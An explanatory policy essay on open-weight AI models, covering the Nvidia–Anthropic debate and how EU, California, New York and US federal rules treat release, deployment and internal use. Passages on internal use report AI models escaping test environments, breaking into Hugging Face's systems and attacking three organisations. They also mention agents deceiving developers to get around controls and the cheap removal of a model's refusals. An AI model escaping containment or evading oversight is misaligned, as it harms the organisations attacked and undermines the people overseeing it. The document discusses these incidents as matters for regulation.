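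Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with an economic argument. Universities and small businesses can build on models they could never afford to train. They can use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for a leading one only when they need it. Competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers then lowers prices, and customers can't be locked in to a single supplier.

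Its argument about safety is more contentious. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of them. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength that they can inspect and adapt. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that when a society depends on only a few of them, the failure of one can cause widespread disruption. The sudden suspension of Fable 5 a month earlier was a good example, although the signatories don't mention it.

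Three days later Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that develop open security tools. It argued that blanket restrictions on the strongest open systems would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. It also said the world needs both closed and open models, and called for rigorous evaluation and rules against malicious use. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, because everyone who runs their own model needs the kind of processors it sells, but that doesn't make its argument about defenders wrong.

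### The case for restraint

Seger and colleagues explain why lessons from open-source software may not apply to AI. When volunteers find a flaw in a program, someone can usually fix it and users can install the fix. Flaws in a model take longer to find and are harder to fix, while attackers can remove its safeguards and add new abilities through training. They therefore expect openness to favour attackers more as models improve, although it has brought large net benefits so far.

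Anthropic had not signed the letter. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped the two companies together, but OpenAI and Google had signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI may not have changed its mind, since a company can consistently support open weights in general and want more scrutiny of the strongest models.

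Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. In his statement, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation.

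Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from stricter rules for its open competitors. Axios reports that critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call this a risk of regulatory capture. The suspicion is reasonable and is a good argument for having someone other than Anthropic design the tests, but it doesn't answer the point about vaccines.

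According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September. Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed a ban, but they disagree, mainly about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capable open model. The answer probably differs by field. The case that defenders gain more is strongest in computer security, where a company can use the same model to find a flaw and repair it within days, though Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests that attackers may sometimes be quicker even there. The argument for restraint is much stronger in biology, because nobody can protect a whole population as quickly as a company can patch software.

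A developer whose model is excellent at repairing software and dangerously good at virology may be able to separate the two abilities. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, and Tse and colleagues describe recent attempts to confine selected abilities to parts of a model that the developer can leave out of the release. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale. Until it works on large models, the developer can't release the weights with one ability and not the other, so it should keep them closed and offer the software skills through an API.

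## How laws treat deployment and release

A developer that posts a model's weights but runs no service has released the model without deploying it. If the model is large enough, however, the developer has "deployed" it under California law and "placed it on the market" under European Union law. To determine which duties apply, the developer has to compare what it did with the definitions in each law rather than rely on the wording of its announcement.

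### The terms in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Two of its four main terms apply only to systems.

| Term | Meaning in the Act | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Making available | Supplying something for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Systems and general-purpose models |
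| Placing on the market | Making it available on the EU market for the first time | Systems and general-purpose models |
| Putting into service | Supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or for one's own use, in the EU and for its intended purpose | Systems |
| Deployer | A person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use | Systems |

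A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The company can be outside the EU. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an accounting firm whose staff use ChatGPT at work is a deployer. The terms are easy to misread because most people would say that OpenAI deploys ChatGPT and the accountants only use it.

The European Commission published guidelines on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can place a model on the market through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app that contains the model, so it does not matter under these rules whether API access counts as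 a release.

The Commission also considers a model to be placed on the market, even if no outsider can access it, when a company uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or that affect people's rights in the EU. An insurer that trained its own general-purpose model and used it only to decide European customers' claims would probably be covered.

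The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations) to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions for narrow models, such as one that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech (European Commission, 2025).

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, even if training has not ended.

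These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### The EU's open-source exemption

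Providers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The European Commission sets three conditions:

- The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must not charge for it.
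- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public.
- The model must not pose systemic risk.

These conditions are looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the provider doesn't have to publish its training code. The larger gpt-oss model doesn't meet that definition but, with its Apache 2.0 licence, probably qualifies for the exemption. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours. Even if every chip had run constantly at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly its top speed at 16-bit precision, the total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold for systemic risk.

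Licences with commercial thresholds are more doubtful, because it is hard to argue that everyone may freely use and distribute a model with a $20 million threshold like Muse Spark Open's.

The largest open models may lose the exemption because of their size, whatever their licence. Developers often estimate training computation with a simple formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

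Training Amazon's Ergo, which has 55 billion active parameters, on more than about 30 trillion tokens would take over 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that open models provide. This justification is strong for the architecture, which anyone can inspect, but weaker for the training data. The provider of a closed model has to tell its business customers what type of data it used, where the data came from and how it selected the data, while someone who builds on an exempt open model may have only the public summary of the training data.

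In 2026 the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Verdict reports that the rules for most of these systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The delay gives a hospital more time if it builds a high-risk system on open weights, but it does not apply to the developer of the weights.

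### What "deploy" means in California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys such a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software.

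Posting weights fits this definition, since people who download a model can do all of these things with it. Offering an API or a chatbot also fits, whether or not users pay, because outsiders can use the model. California's "deploy" therefore includes both model release and external deployment.

The definition leaves out access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company can send its model to outside testers without deploying it. But a company that gives its model to security firms so they can protect their customers has probably deployed it, even if it vetted every firm.

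A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on those uses and the "release date", a term the law doesn't define. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

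A company that uses a model only internally doesn't deploy it under SB 53, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report. But if its revenue is above the threshold, other clauses apply to internal use. It must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and it must review its safeguards before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may not see them.

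New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines "deploy" the same way California's law does.

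An earlier bill published by the New York State Senate defined "deploy" to include "to use a frontier model", which would have covered internal use. The RAISE Act's current definition does not, so older summaries of the act may be misleading on this point. But another part of the law covers internal use, because running a model for a company's own staff in New York counts as operating it. Under that part, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even partly, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

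New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### US federal policy on open weights

Federal policy is mostly voluntary, and it changed several times in 2026. Some of the changes became public only through unnamed sources.

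| Date | Development | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | NTIA advises the government to monitor open weights, not restrict them for now | Official report |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump orders a voluntary system for testing models before release | Official order |
| 4 August 2026 | Officials tell companies that they won't test open-weight models | Press reports, unnamed sources |
| 13 August 2026 | The White House is said to be preparing to include the strongest open models | Press report |
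| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign an accord on internal controls and audits | Official, voluntary commitments |

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open-weight models or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act.

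Under the June 2026 order, developers of the most advanced models can give the government early access so that it can test them for cybersecurity risks. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) describes this access as coming before a "broader release". Here "release" has its everyday meaning, since the early-access system was designed with hosted models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's in mind.

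On 4 August the administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Three people familiar with the policy gave much the same account in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House had not yet published the framework.

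Exempting open models from government testing is easier to defend if they are much weaker than closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues suggest they were, but some had come within a few months of the best closed models at hacking. The exemption would also mean testing the models that developers can still correct after launch while leaving untested the ones they can't.

Nine days later PYMNTS, citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the level of the leading closed ones. This rule would be more sensible because it would depend on what a model can do and not on how its developer distributes it. It would also be hard to apply, since officials would have to decide when a model had reached that level, and it can reach that level at different times in hacking and in general ability. The report describes a plan rather than a final rule.

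The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves". On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

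Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, are among the six, so the Accord isn't only for companies with closed models. But it concerns how a company manages its risks and does not replace a rule about which models the government tests. Neither the June order nor the Accord requires a developer to submit a model for testing before posting the weights. The government does have other powers, which it used when it sent Anthropic the Fable 5 directive.

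### Three models under these rules

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains three models, each with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It offers one through an API, releases the weights of another for free, and keeps the third for its own staff.

| | EU AI Act | California, and New York from January 2027 | Federal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **API model** | Placed on the market, with systemic-risk duties | Deployed; transparency report due by launch | Voluntary |
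| **Free open weights** | Placed on the market, with the same duties and no open-source exemption | Deployed; transparency report due by posting | Voluntary at most; reports conflict on whether open models are included |
| **Internal model** | Disputed | Not deployed, but duties for internal use apply | Probably outside it, if nobody plans a wider release |

The model offered through an API is the simplest case. Customers in the EU can use it, so under EU law the company has placed it on the market. The company's customers in California are third parties, so under California law it has deployed the model. If the company later adds a chatbot, it also supplies an AI system, and some rules for systems may apply.

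**Open weights.** The company gets no exemption in the EU because its model is 20 times over the threshold for systemic risk. It would have fewer duties for a much smaller model. The larger gpt-oss model is probably exempt from the EU's documentation duties, and it falls outside both state laws because its training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

A staged release is harder to classify. Suppose a company opens an API to a model in March and posts the same model's weights in June. Under California law, the company deployed the model in March, and it must file a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. It could argue that it doesn't have to file another report in June, even though people can now remove the model's refusals and the March report may have covered only the filtered API.

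The EU's rules handle this better. The company places the model on the market only once, in March, but its duty to assess systemic risk continues. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests more thorough measures "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", and posting the weights is surely such a decision.

**Internal use**, the third model, raises the hardest legal questions, and the EU may soon have to answer some of them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

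In October the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asked both companies for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests to model developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

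No formal investigation had begun by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing investigations and could open them in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

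Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Two exemptions could prevent the Commission from enforcing the Act in such a case. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's powers stress that both lab incidents happened during tests.

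The Commission could give several replies. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The guidelines offer some support for this, because they require risk assessment throughout a model's lifecycle, which they define as starting with its main pre-training run. They also treat the provider's later versions as the same model, so if the escaped agents used a new version of a model already on sale, the company was arguably not testing it "before" placing it on the market.

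Another reply relies on an exception for real-world tests. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the exemption for development doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as temporary testing outside the laboratory. Hugging Face's servers were outside OpenAI's laboratory. But the Act's rules for such tests assume a planned trial with human participants and official approval, so they don't fit an escape.

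The exemption seems strongest for a new model that nobody outside the company could use, and weakest for an updated version of a commercial product. The Commission's guidelines can't settle when it applies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The legal position is different again if staff use a model for their work instead of testing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* considers several ways the Act could cover such use. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system, and the Act can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output. But neither argument does much to establish the most important safety duties, because those fall on providers of models and "putting into service" applies only to systems. To impose those duties, the Commission would have to show that the company had placed the model on the market, for instance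 because the company's products depended on it.

OpenAI's internal mathematics model is a good test of these arguments. European mathematicians can use its proofs, which might count as using its output in the EU. But OpenAI could reply that it used the model solely for scientific research and that the research exemption also covers outputs. This reply would be much weaker if OpenAI also used the model to write its commercial software.

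Companies use many models internally before releasing them to the public. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its launch, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. Under the Commission's interpretation of the model lifecycle, the provider of such a model today would also have to assess systemic risks during those months. A company that never launched its model could argue that it had never become a provider.

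California's law avoids most of this dispute by mentioning internal use directly, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A company has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophe only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. If an agent escaped and broke into a few companies but hurt nobody, its developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour reporting deadline wouldn't cover incidents that fall outside it.

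### When someone else changes the weights

In the EU, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model usually doesn't become the provider of a new one. The European Commission sets the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original. For the larger gpt-oss model, that would be about 700,000 chip-hours. A hospital that fine-tuned it on eight chips for a week would use 1,344 chip-hours, or about 0.2% of the threshold.

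A company that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission.

The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but how much computation a change takes is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computation. Someone who did this to a model with systemic risk and posted the result would not become a provider under the Commission's rule. The original developer would still have to assess the risks of its own model, including the foreseeable risk that people would alter it.

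The state laws leave a similar gap. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute doesn't meet that definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them aren't frontier developers either. The original developer's transparency report describes the original model, and nobody has to publish one for the start-up's fine-tuned version.

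A company that changes the weights can still have duties because of what it builds. If a recruitment firm downloads gpt-oss, fine-tunes it to rank job applicants and sells the tool in the EU under its own name, the firm is the provider of an AI system. The Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the firm, not OpenAI, will have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. An employer that buys the tool is a deployer, with duties of its own.

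If someone is harmed, a court may have to divide the blame under ordinary liability or criminal law, as the Shanghai court did in the AlienChat case. New York's law lets a large developer claim that another person or company was responsible for the harm. That claim would be stronger if the developer could show what was in the weights it published and how the altered version differed.
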